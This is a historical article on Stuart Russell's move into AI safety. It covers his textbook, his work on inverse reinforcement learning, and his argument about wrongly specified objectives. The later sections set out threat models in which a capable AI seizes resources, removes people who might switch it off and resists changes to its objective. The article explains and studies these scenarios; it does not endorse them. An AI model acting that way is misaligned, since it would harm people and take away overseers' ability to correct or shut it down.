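# Stuart Russell's turn to AI safety: provably beneficial AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

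## Russell's career and the AI textbook before 2013

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). Around 2013 he began to argue publicly that it was dangerous for his field to aim at machines that carry out whatever objective people give them, because people are bad at stating objectives. He then proposed an alternative, which he calls provably beneficial AI, and in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley to develop it. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the argument to general readers.

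Russell later criticised the goal that he had taught to a generation of students through his own textbook. Much of the technical material for the alternative came from his earlier research, which he had done for other reasons.

### From physics to computer science

Russell was born in Portsmouth in 1962 and started programming as a schoolboy in London. He recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that a computer science course at a nearby college got him out of compulsory rugby. For the course, he wrote a program that taught itself noughts and crosses. He then wrote a chess program and ran it on a mainframe at Imperial College. He considered programming a hobby and took his degree in physics at Oxford.

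Particle theory put Russell off. In *Defining Intelligence*, an interview for the website Edge, Russell (2017) describes a conversation with the Oxford physicist Chris Llewellyn Smith, who was translating the 81 grand unified theories then in existence into mathematical logic to see which of them really differed. Llewellyn Smith had finished 64 and found only three distinct theories among them. Two had no observable consequences, and testing the third would have taken 10³¹ years.

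Russell left for Stanford in 1982. He worked first with Doug Lenat, who hoped that a learning program called Eurisko would grow into an arbitrarily intelligent system, and then with the more mathematical Michael Genesereth. In his thesis, he studied how a learning program can use prior knowledge to learn faster from new experience. He joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. He gave little thought to controlling intelligent machines in these years, and describes his younger self as "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist".

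### Deciding well with limited computation

Much of Russell's early research concerns rational agents. An agent, in AI, is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent chooses the actions it expects will best achieve its objective, given what it has perceived. The objective may be a plain goal, such as reaching a certain place, or it may be a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better. An agent with a utility function weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total, the expected utility:

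EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, e) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, and e is the agent's evidence so far.

Suppose a traveller can go to the airport by taxi or by train. With the taxi, there is an 80% chance of arriving in time for breakfast and a 20% chance of missing the flight. The train is certain to catch the flight but leaves no time to eat. Suppose the flight with breakfast is worth 100, the flight without breakfast 90, and a missed flight 0. The taxi's expected value is 80 and the train's is 90, so a rational agent takes the train. If the flight without breakfast is worth only 70, the same agent takes the taxi. In both cases the agent takes these numbers as given and doesn't check whether they match what the traveller cares about.

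In the 1980s and 1990s Russell's complaint about this ideal was different. He argued that no machine could live up to it, because finding the best action means considering everything that might follow, which is infeasible even in chess. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Devika Subramanian, then at Cornell, observe that a program that fully works out the right chess move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Since it makes little sense to demand the best action from an agent that lacks the time to find it, they propose looking for the best program instead. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, and at least one of these, which they call "bounded optimal", will do best on average in the environments where the machine has to work. They construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using a model of an automated mail-sorting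 facility as an example.

A companion idea is rational metareasoning, in which a program estimates how much each possible computation would improve its eventual decision and does the most valuable one first. A chess player using this method spends no time working out how to win after an unlikely blunder by the opponent. Russell developed the idea with Eric Wefald, his co-author on *Do the Right Thing* (1991), and says he is proudest of it and bounded optimality among his work from that period. The psychologist Tom Griffiths, in *Humans*, credits Russell with bounded optimality and relates it to his own account of how people reason with limited mental resources. Russell and Subramanian, however, trace the term to a 1987 paper by Eric Horvitz.

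Bounded optimality changed what it meant to pursue an objective well, but the designer still supplied the objective as a utility function. The theory ranked programs by how well they did on that function.

### The textbook

Russell began writing a textbook at a bad time for AI. In the 1980s companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning with rules collected in interviews. A medical system used rules to reason from symptoms to diseases. As the rules multiplied, long chains of them counted the same evidence twice or gave conclusions far too much certainty. Judea Pearl's 1988 book offered a solution in Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. The chance that meningitis produces a stiff neck is much the same everywhere, while the chance that a stiff neck means meningitis depends on whether there is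 an epidemic or the patient has just been in a car crash. It is therefore safer to record the first kind of probability and calculate the second.

This came too late for the industry, which collapsed at the end of the decade, and AI lost funding and students as a result. At a dinner in 1993, Russell found that people from Wall Street thought AI no longer existed. He feared for the academic field as well, partly because its teachers still relied on books from the 1970s and early 1980s. Those books covered natural language, search and game playing without connecting them. His own lecture notes had grown to about 200 pages. He planned to write a book with his Berkeley colleague Robert Wilensky, but they could not agree on what AI was. Norvig, a former student of Wilensky's then working at Sun, became his co-author instead. The first edition came out in late 1994.

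The textbook was organized around the idea of the rational agent. Russell and Norvig treated each branch of AI as a way of choosing actions well under particular assumptions about the environment. Search algorithms are suitable if the agent can observe the whole situation, every action has a predictable result and nobody else is acting. An agent with an opponent needs game-playing methods, and one whose actions have uncertain results needs probability and utilities.

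This was also a change in what the field meant by success. AI researchers had usually defined an intelligent system as one that finds a plan guaranteed to reach its goal. By that standard the traveller should take the train, but if trains can break down too, no plan meets the standard. Expected utility still gives an answer, and it allows for trade-offs between one good thing and another. The idea already existed in economics as rationality and in control theory as optimal control, and in 1983 Jon Doyle had proposed defining AI as the computational study of rational behaviour. Russell and Norvig's textbook made it the organising principle of an introductory course, and connected AI with statistics, economics and operations research, where much of the relevant mathematics already existed. By Russell's account, few AI researchers at the time had even heard of Markov decision processes, the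 standard model in operations research for sequential decisions under uncertainty.

The book has since become the standard text, used at more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries according to the Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*. Its first edition included a short section on what would happen if AI succeeded, but the rest was about how to make it succeed.

### Learning from rewards, and inferring them

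Reinforcement learning is one of the methods that rest on Markov decision processes. In such a process, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for behaviour that collects the most reward over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not choose the rewards. In chess, a designer can readily specify them as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

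For most tasks, the reward is harder to specify. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a busy motorway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but this doesn't account for keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and adding such considerations by hand takes a lot of trial and error.

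Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the problem by starting with known behaviour and finding the reward the agent is trying to collect. In Russell's usual example, as he gave it to Quanta Magazine, a household robot watches its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that the owner values coffee in the morning.

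Arora and Doshi credit Russell with introducing the problem of inverse reinforcement learning to AI in a 1998 paper. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a mathematical treatment and the first three algorithms. Researchers in other fields had already worked on similar problems. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objectives a given control rule would optimise. Economists had been inferring preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two disciplines independently arrived at much the same equations. Russell's claim to be a founder is therefore sound if it refers to machine learning.

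Ng and Russell wanted a model of how people and animals learn, and a way to give an artificial agent a reward function that would make it succeed at a task. They did not give safety as a reason. Russell had also pointed out in 1998 that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a copied routine does. For example, a robot that has learned the goal of making coffee can work out new movements when the coffee machine changes, but one that has only memorised its owner's movements cannot.

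Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward for drinking coffee explains the owner's mornings. So does a reward twice as large. So does a reward of zero for everything, since no behaviour is then better than any other. There are less obvious cases. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s,a) for action a in state s with

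r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and E denotes its average over what may happen. Over any course of action the added terms cancel from one step to the next, and all that remains is −h of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. An agent that pursues r′ therefore behaves exactly like one that pursues r, and no amount of watching in the same kitchen will tell them apart. In a different kitchen they may come apart. Rawat and Rust stress that rewards which fit past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes, which weakens the hope that an inferred reward will transfer. They cite a 2021 proof that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can settle the reward up to a constant.

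Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to deal with the ambiguity, choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This made the problem easy to solve by linear programming, but a wide margin is not evidence that the reward is the true one. Their method also assumed that the person observed was acting optimally. Later researchers addressed both limitations. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a Bayesian version that assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one, and Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed methods that allow for noisy and imperfect demonstrations. In 2008 Ziebart's group used the approach to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and got nearly 80% right on trips held back for testing. Another team inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and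 used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Both applications involved narrow tasks and skilled demonstrators, conditions that do not hold when inferring what people want in general.

### Russell's standing by 2013

By then Russell had received most of the honours in his field. The US National Science Foundation made him a Presidential Young Investigator in 1990, according to Porchlight Books' *About Stuart Russell*, and in 1995 he shared the Computers and Thought Award, the leading international prize for AI researchers under 35. He later became a fellow of the main American societies for AI and for computing, won a national teaching award in 2005, and held a visiting chair in Paris from 2012. His former doctoral students Eric Xing and Shlomo Zilberstein and his former postdoctoral researchers Daphne Koller, Nir Friedman and Nando de Freitas all became professors.

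The textbook gave Russell a different kind of authority. He and Subramanian wrote in 1995 that the property AI researchers choose to study "determines the nature of the field", and most students who entered AI after that first read a statement of that property in Russell and Norvig's textbook.

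## What changed between 2013 and 2014

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he had become convinced that the danger of superhuman AI belonged in the mainstream of his field, and that it was possibly the most important question facing humanity. Documents from the time suggest that he had been worried long before then. He had been asking what would happen if AI succeeded since the first edition of his textbook, and the third edition, in 2009, already contained a version of the argument he later became known for. In 2013 he came to think the problem was urgent and began to press it in public, though he did not yet have a technical approach to it.

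Some of the best-known episodes rest on what Russell said years afterwards, so it matters when each account dates from.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2012 and 2014 | Russell has an idea about the purpose of AI on the Paris Metro | Interviews given after 2019 |
| Around 2013 | Human Rights Watch emails him about autonomous weapons | His recollection in 2023 |
| 9 August 2013 | He chairs a panel on the future of AI in Beijing | His slides, and a panellist's account from the same month |
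| November 2013 | He gives a talk at Dulwich Picture Gallery | His 2019 book |
| 28 February 2014 | He discusses AI risk with GiveWell | GiveWell's notes of the conversation |
| April 2014 | He writes an article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek | The article |

### The textbook's passages on risk

Russell traces the question to a novel. He read David Lodge's *Small World* because his parents had sold their house in Birmingham to Lodge. In one scene, a young literary theorist dismays a panel of eminent critics by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. Russell, who had just moved to Berkeley, thought someone could ask the leaders of AI a similar question. He and Norvig ended their first edition with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes and came to no firm conclusion.

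In 2017, Russell said that even in 1994 he could see that success in AI might bring mass unemployment. He could also see a problem of control. A gorilla, if asked, would probably say that its ancestors should not have produced humans. But Russell had no good explanation of why people would lose control of machines they had designed themselves. The gorilla comparison didn't explain this, because gorillas did not design humans.

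In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most people in AI were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances. He recalled this some fifteen years later in an interview with GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, which published its notes as *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

The AAAI, the main American society for AI research, took up the subject around 2009 by convening a panel. One of the panel's three working groups dealt with the pace of AI, concerns about it, and control. Horvitz and Selman's *Report from the Panel Chairs* lists 25 members, including Russell's former co-author Andrew Ng but not Russell. His absence weakly suggests that colleagues did not yet associate him with the topic. By his later account, the panel mainly concluded that such technology was too far off to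 be a present concern.

Russell and Norvig had much more to say on the matter in the third edition of their textbook, which came out in 2009. The forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* points out that they raise it as early as page 27. They write that guaranteeing that researchers create "Friendly AI" is a concern, and they cite Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the term for AI designed from the start not to want to harm people. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit outside academia.

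Chapter 26 contains a list of six risks. Five of them, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth, the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages, from which MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes at length. Russell and Norvig describe three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software:

- It could misjudge the state of the world. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack.
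- It could have the wrong utility function. If people tell a machine to minimise human suffering, its best plan is to kill everyone as soon as possible, since humans will always find some way to suffer.
- It could learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. Russell and Norvig call this the most serious possibility. They connect it with the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design ever better machines.

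They also warn against giving a program a utility function that never changes, because a super-powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. They repeat a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

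This is the best evidence that Russell's later position grew out of an old worry. The machine that ends suffering by ending humanity has a misspecified objective, one that omits or distorts something people care about. Russell made such objectives the centre of his case five years later, but in 2009 he and Norvig treated them as one danger among several and thought another one worse. They were also largely reporting other people's ideas, perhaps loosely. One reader of the forum post complained that Yudkowsky's paper did not propose the "checks and balances" between AI systems that the textbook attributes to him. Russell describes the people who worried about superhuman AI at that time as mostly outsiders to the field.

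### Beijing and Dulwich

On 9 August 2013, Russell chaired a panel he had organised at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, the field's main international meeting. He called it "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?". The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), an Oxford research group that supplied one of the panellists, announced that the panel would discuss the balance of risks and benefits and what the field should do now to forestall future risks.

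Russell's slides for the panel, *The Future of AI*, start with why researchers do AI. They want to create intelligent systems, think more intelligence is better, and believe they can succeed. He wrote that progress is accelerating, that an industrial and military race is under way, and that there may soon be a roadmap. Success, he wrote, would be the biggest event in human history, and on the next slide he added "and perhaps the last event in human history". He finished with questions that the slides don't answer: what the best and worst plausible outcomes are, whether researchers can affect which one they get, and whether the solutions would be technical or social.

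Bryson (2013), a panellist who wrote up the discussion that same month in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalls an intense but cordial argument about whether humanity ever really faces threats to its existence. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the development of Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic. When someone in the audience asked what exactly the panel was recommending, Russell, as far as Bryson could remember, wanted AI researchers to think hard and get organised, as scientists had done over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had. Bryson had expected a small audience because it was a Friday afternoon and there were no more research talks, but the hall was full, fuller than for many of the plenary lectures. AI researchers were evidently more curious about the subject than Russell's impression from the 1990s would suggest, though attending a panel does not show that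 they were working on the problem.

Three months later he spoke at Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, to an audience of mostly retired people without a scientific background. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose the last, because such an AI could help avert catastrophe and bring about eternal life and interstellar travel, if these are possible. He then asked what people would do if they learned that aliens would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He suggested that there would be pandemonium, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming.

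Russell's Beijing slides already included the line about the last event in human history that he quotes from his Dulwich talk in *Human Compatible*, and he showed them to several hundred of his peers or more. The book is therefore not quite right to present Dulwich as the place where he first tried out his ideas in public. The Dulwich talk may have been the first time he made the case to people outside the field.

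In both talks Russell argued that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be enormously important. Neither the slides nor his summary of the Dulwich talk explains why people would lose control of it, the same gap he later recognised in his 1994 thinking. The comparison with aliens has the same weakness as the one with gorillas, since nobody on Earth would have designed the aliens.

### The email from Human Rights Watch

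Russell came to autonomous weapons separately, through Human Rights Watch. In Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived* (2023), he recalled being a member when the organisation emailed its Northern California council, around 2013, about a new campaign against "killer robots", weapons that select and attack people without human involvement. The campaign's main argument was that robots could not tell civilians from legitimate targets.

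As an AI researcher, Russell took this as something of an insult and thought his field could probably solve the problem. He was also puzzled that an organisation with decades of experience documenting human atrocities now seemed to be saying that humans behaved well on the battlefield. But when he thought about how the technology would develop, he found a different reason to object to the weapons. They would become small and agile, and because none would need a human pilot, a few people could launch very large swarms of them. The swarms would amount to weapons of mass destruction, cheap enough for terrorists and criminal gangs. He wrote back that he disagreed with the campaign's arguments but that everyone should put all their efforts into a ban.

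The objection that autonomous weapons could cause mass destruction would become stronger if AI researchers made the weapons better at recognising their targets, but it does not require them to be superintelligent. It is separate from the problem of control, because the weapons would be doing what the people who launched them wanted.

It is hard to say how much of this reasoning dates from 2013. In evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), Russell said that he had been involved in the discussions since around 2014, and that mass launches had been the AI community's main concern since around 2015. According to GiveWell's notes from February 2014, he pointed out that existing drones could easily be modified so that an operator could send them to find and kill people by programmed criteria. He thought a treaty was still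 possible because military thinkers were divided on the benefits of autonomous weapons. The notes do not mention swarms or mass destruction. Either he or GiveWell may have left the point out, but there is no dated evidence from 2013 or early 2014 that he had reached it.

### The idea on the Paris Metro

Russell held the Chaire Blaise Pascal, a visiting chair in Paris, until 2014, according to O'Reilly's *Stuart Russell*. He joined a choir while living there. One evening on the Metro, he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, the choral version of the *Adagio for Strings*, when he had what several interviewers have called an epiphany.

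Accounts differ on the date. The magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, based partly on an interview in autumn 2022, puts it on a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was on his way to rehearse the piece. TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a summary of a later interview, gives 2013. De Quetteville's Daily Telegraph interview, *Will AI rule the world?*, put it "nearly 10 years ago". That interview appeared while General Sir Nick Carter was head of the British armed forces, a post he left in 2021, so taken literally the phrase means about 2012 or earlier. Journalists round their figures, though, and any date while Russell held the Paris chair is possible.

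The accounts also differ on how much of the idea he worked out that evening. In the Telegraph version, the music made him think about the quality of human experience. He thought that if AI had a purpose, it was to improve that quality, and then that an AI does not know what the quality of human experience is. He found this an interesting new way of thinking about AI and "tucked it away". In *AI and Uncertainty*, the idea is much closer to a finished theory. It was that machines should work with people instead of pursuing a fixed objective, and must therefore be uncertain about what people want. A key part of the epiphany was that this uncertainty is permanent.

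The more modest version fits better with what Russell was saying at the time. If he had already seen by February 2014 that uncertainty about the objective was the key, GiveWell's notes on a long conversation with him about how to make AI safe would probably mention it, but they don't. If the Metro ride took place later in 2014, there is no conflict, but then the episode cannot explain why he began to speak out in 2013. Either way, it explains more about where his solution came from than about why he was alarmed.

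### What he told GiveWell

GiveWell's notes from a conversation with Russell on 28 February 2014 are the best contemporary record of his thinking. He spoke to GiveWell analyst Alexander Berger and Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student, when GiveWell was looking into the social implications of AI research. The notes are an overview of his main points, so the wording is mostly not his.

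Russell thought the case for putting the subject off had been stronger five or ten years earlier. Since then, progress had accelerated in many parts of AI, and autonomous systems had improved. The economic incentives had become immense, since a marginal improvement to an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars to a company or even to an individual researcher. He expected a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, as there had been with nuclear weapons, and he doubted that regulation would keep up. He thought AI's effects would probably be positive on balance, but that the range of possible outcomes was very wide. Earlier workshops on human-level AI had covered whether it was feasible but not that range of outcomes.

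Russell's reasons for acting in 2014 were that the field was moving faster and had more money behind it. He did not say that he had discovered a new danger or that he had been wrong to work on AI. His account fits an old worry becoming urgent much better than it fits a change of mind.

He gave four reasons why his colleagues paid so little attention. First, the topic did not seem serious, because for years it had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Second, many experts were deeply invested in the benefits of AI and reacted defensively to talk of risk, which they heard as a technophobic attack on their field. Third, working on abstract long-term risks took time away from current projects. Fourth, the AI community was large and fragmented, with no single international organisation to offer guidance on ethics and good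 practice.

Russell told the defensive colleagues that they had misunderstood the trade-off. He argued that the benefits of advanced AI were enormous, but that people would get none of them if they deployed it recklessly, because society would tolerate such a technology only if it seemed safe. He compared it to nuclear power.

The four reasons explain the colleagues' silence but do not show that they were mistaken. Opportunity cost, in particular, can be a good reason to work on something else. It was a good reason in 2014 if researchers could do little useful work on long-term risk, and Russell conceded much of that point. He said researchers were silent partly because they had no obvious framework for studying these questions rigorously, and he called the lack of a technical framework the key obstacle to progress. Without one, researchers had no starting point for proving theorems or running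 experiments.

In Russell's account, nobody knew how to write down a utility function that would let an AI pick out the best outcome without risking unacceptable decisions. Reinforcement learning did not avoid the problem, because someone still had to define when the machine received a reward. He thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that pursues paperclip production at the expense of everything else applied to both methods. The only available model for getting an intelligent system to behave more or less sensibly among humans was raising children, and he considered it a very open question whether any of that would carry over to machines.

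He also discussed a more limited kind of AI, a superintelligent theorem-prover that only judges whether statements are true. It would be less dangerous than an agent that makes decisions, because most of the harm would depend on people choosing to act on its results. In theory, it could even check whether the design of a superintelligent agent was safe. But it would need a formal definition of "safe", and experts disagreed on whether anyone could provide one. His later program of provably beneficial AI faces the same difficulty.

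Russell's earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning does not come up in the notes, although inferring objectives from behaviour is a third possibility besides writing them down and rewarding the machine by hand. That work later became one of the starting points for his own framework, the assistance game. In February 2014 he had a plan for finding a framework. He proposed that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two. They would then need a few years to publish the framework and get some useful technical results. After that, government funders such as the National Science Foundation might pay for a full research program, though he thought they were unlikely to do so sooner.

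### The article with Hawking

By the time he spoke to GiveWell, Russell had joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies threats to human survival. He told GiveWell that CSER was trying to move AI risk from abstract theorising to real technical inquiry, and that its efforts were still at an early stage. By May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark were also on the board (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014).

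The article that brought the three together began with the film *Transcendence*. In April 2014 Russell was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to ask for an interview about the film, which had not yet opened in Paris. He told the writer Martin Ford, in the interview *Stuart J. Russell*, that he stopped in Boston on the way back and went straight from the plane to a cinema, knowing little about the film. Johnny Depp plays a professor of AI in the Berkeley computer science department, and when an anti-AI terrorist shot the professor, Russell found himself shrinking into his seat. The professor's colleagues upload his brain to a quantum computer, and the result threatens to take over the world.

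Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek then wrote what was ostensibly a review of the film, which The Independent ran under a headline that began with Hawking's name. Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), warned readers against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. They pointed to self-driving cars, a computer's victory on *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri as early products of a technological arms race. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. They wrote that the effect of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all.

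Much of the article comes from arguments that Russell had been using in his talks since the previous year. One is that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Another is that if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would not simply tell them to call when they got here, yet this was more or less how it was treating AI. Russell was the only computer scientist among the four who wrote the article, but readers who took it for a physicist's warning about a field he did not work in were mistaken about the source of a good part of it.

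The article ended with an appeal for research. The authors wrote that little serious work was going on outside four non-profit institutes. Three of the authors were advisers to one of these, CSER. They did not explain what would make a superintelligent machine hard to control. Russell focused on his own explanation, a wrongly specified objective, in a short essay for Edge that November.

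## Why a wrongly specified objective is dangerous

Russell wrote his Edge essay for an online discussion that began with *The Myth Of AI* (2014) by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier argued that belief in superhuman machines resembled a religion and distracted people from real problems. He asked readers to imagine cheap drones built to assassinate people. The drones would be equally deadly whether disaffected teenagers or an algorithm sent them out, so he thought society should worry about the drones rather than the algorithm. Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited responses and mentioned Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* as one of the things behind the debate.

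Russell's response, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, was one of the last to arrive. In it he gave a reason why people might lose control of machines they had designed themselves, which he had not done in his 2013 talks. Researchers who later surveyed the field presented this argument to their respondents.

### The argument

Russell starts by setting aside two arguments that he finds unconvincing. One extrapolates from the growth of computing power, and the other supposes that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil. He thought many of the other contributors were answering these and ignoring better ones. He doesn't claim to prove that AI will end the world. He thinks it is enough to show convincingly that the chance is more than infinitesimal, and he reasons as follows:

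1. AI researchers try to build systems that make better decisions. A better decision is one with higher expected utility, and the utility function presumably comes from a human designer.
2. That function may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down.
3. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because these help it to carry out its task.
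4. If the function leaves out something that people care about, the solution that scores best may be very bad for them.
5. A highly capable system with access to the internet, billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure could do harm that nobody can reverse.

Greater capability makes a wrong objective more dangerous. A weak system with the wrong objective wastes some time or money until somebody notices, but a strong one can find solutions its designers never thought of, and it has a reason to stop them from interfering.

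Russell stressed that improving decisions, whatever the utility function, was the mainstream goal of AI research, funded with billions of dollars a year, and "not the secret plot of some lone evil genius". He and Norvig had also organised their textbook around it. The last step is also a partial answer to Lanier, since a machine that can reach people through their screens does not need someone to build it a drone.

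Russell credits the claim about survival and resources to Steve Omohundro and Bostrom. Survival and resources are instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any objective. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), which came out shortly before Russell's comment, explains the idea with a machine whose only objective is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Like Minsky's program for the Riemann hypothesis, the machine has a reason to turn everything within reach into computers. It also has reasons to improve its own software and to get rid of people, who might switch it off or build a rival. It even has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its objective, because it would then stop calculating pi. That last goal is especially awkward because changing the objective is how people would normally correct a mistake.

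The worry about choosing objectives also predated Russell's work. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that designers would have to specify a superintelligence's original motivations, and that it might afterwards be too powerful to stop. Russell's contribution was to trace the danger to his field's ordinary definition of success, and to add a mathematical point about what an objective leaves out.

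### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

Russell wrote that when a system chooses values for n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. The objective gives those other variables no weight, so the system will change them by any amount for even the smallest gain in its objective.

For example, a machine divides 10 units of a resource between two uses, x and y. Its designers have told it to maximise x, but people value x times y.

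| Units for x | Units for y | Machine's score (x) | Value to people (x × y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The machine picks 10 and 0, which is worth nothing, although an even split is worth 25. If it starts from 2 and 8 and shifts one unit at a time, people become better off until it reaches the even split. Someone who checked its work at that point would have seen only improvement and would have good reason to let it continue.

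The designers can add any requirement they notice is missing. If they require y to be at least 3, the machine chooses x = 7 and y = 3, worth 21, which is not bad. It gives y only 3 because any more would reduce x. If the designers have forgotten a third use of the same resource, the machine will leave nothing for that use.

Russell was right to write "often", because the result depends on several conditions. The two uses must compete for the same resource. If y had a separate supply that the machine could not touch, raising x to its limit would do no harm. The machine must also optimise well, since one that moves only a single unit away from the even split leaves people with 24 out of 25. Finally, more x must not make up for the loss of y. If people valued the sum of x and y, every split would be worth 10 and the wrong objective would leave them no worse off.

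Instrumental goals make the first two conditions more likely to hold. A machine that acquires resources will draw on supplies that were previously separate, and one that improves itself becomes a stronger optimiser. Russell lists instrumental goals and omitted variables as separate points, but his argument is stronger if they are combined, since people's ability to switch the machine off may be one of the omitted variables.

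In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), working at Russell's Berkeley center, turned a point he had stated in a single sentence into theorems. In their model, the world has L attributes. People want more of each, but a constraint prevents them from having more of everything at once. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot gradually raises its score to the maximum the constraint allows.

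Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the process would not yet have converged.

The lowest possible value might still be tolerable, so the second theorem covers how far utility can fall. Its condition is that, for every level of utility, however low, the set of achievable states at least that good for people is closed and bounded. Roughly, no attribute can rise or fall without limit while people stay at or above that level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes people below any chosen level, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, there is at least one incomplete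 objective that the robot can pursue to the end while people keep returning to an acceptable level. The theorem makes precise the requirement that more x must not make up for less y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. Total utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. As the system optimises this objective, total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly, whichever two attributes the designers choose. The damage in this case is limited. If all four attributes start at 5, for a total of 20, full optimisation raises the two in the objective to about 7.1 each and reduces the others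 to zero, for a total of about 14.

These results apply to a robot that pursues one objective indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can end up better off if they revise the objective at regular intervals. However, their robot accepts the revisions, and a machine with a reason to protect its current objective might not accept them.

### King Midas

In the Edge essay, Russell calls the problem of omitted variables the old story of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had applied such stories to machines around 1950, as the psychologist Steven Pinker recounts in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). Russell made Midas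 his standard example. Others still use it, including the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who discusses the "King Midas problem" in his book *God AI*. Live Science published an excerpt from the book, *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (2026).

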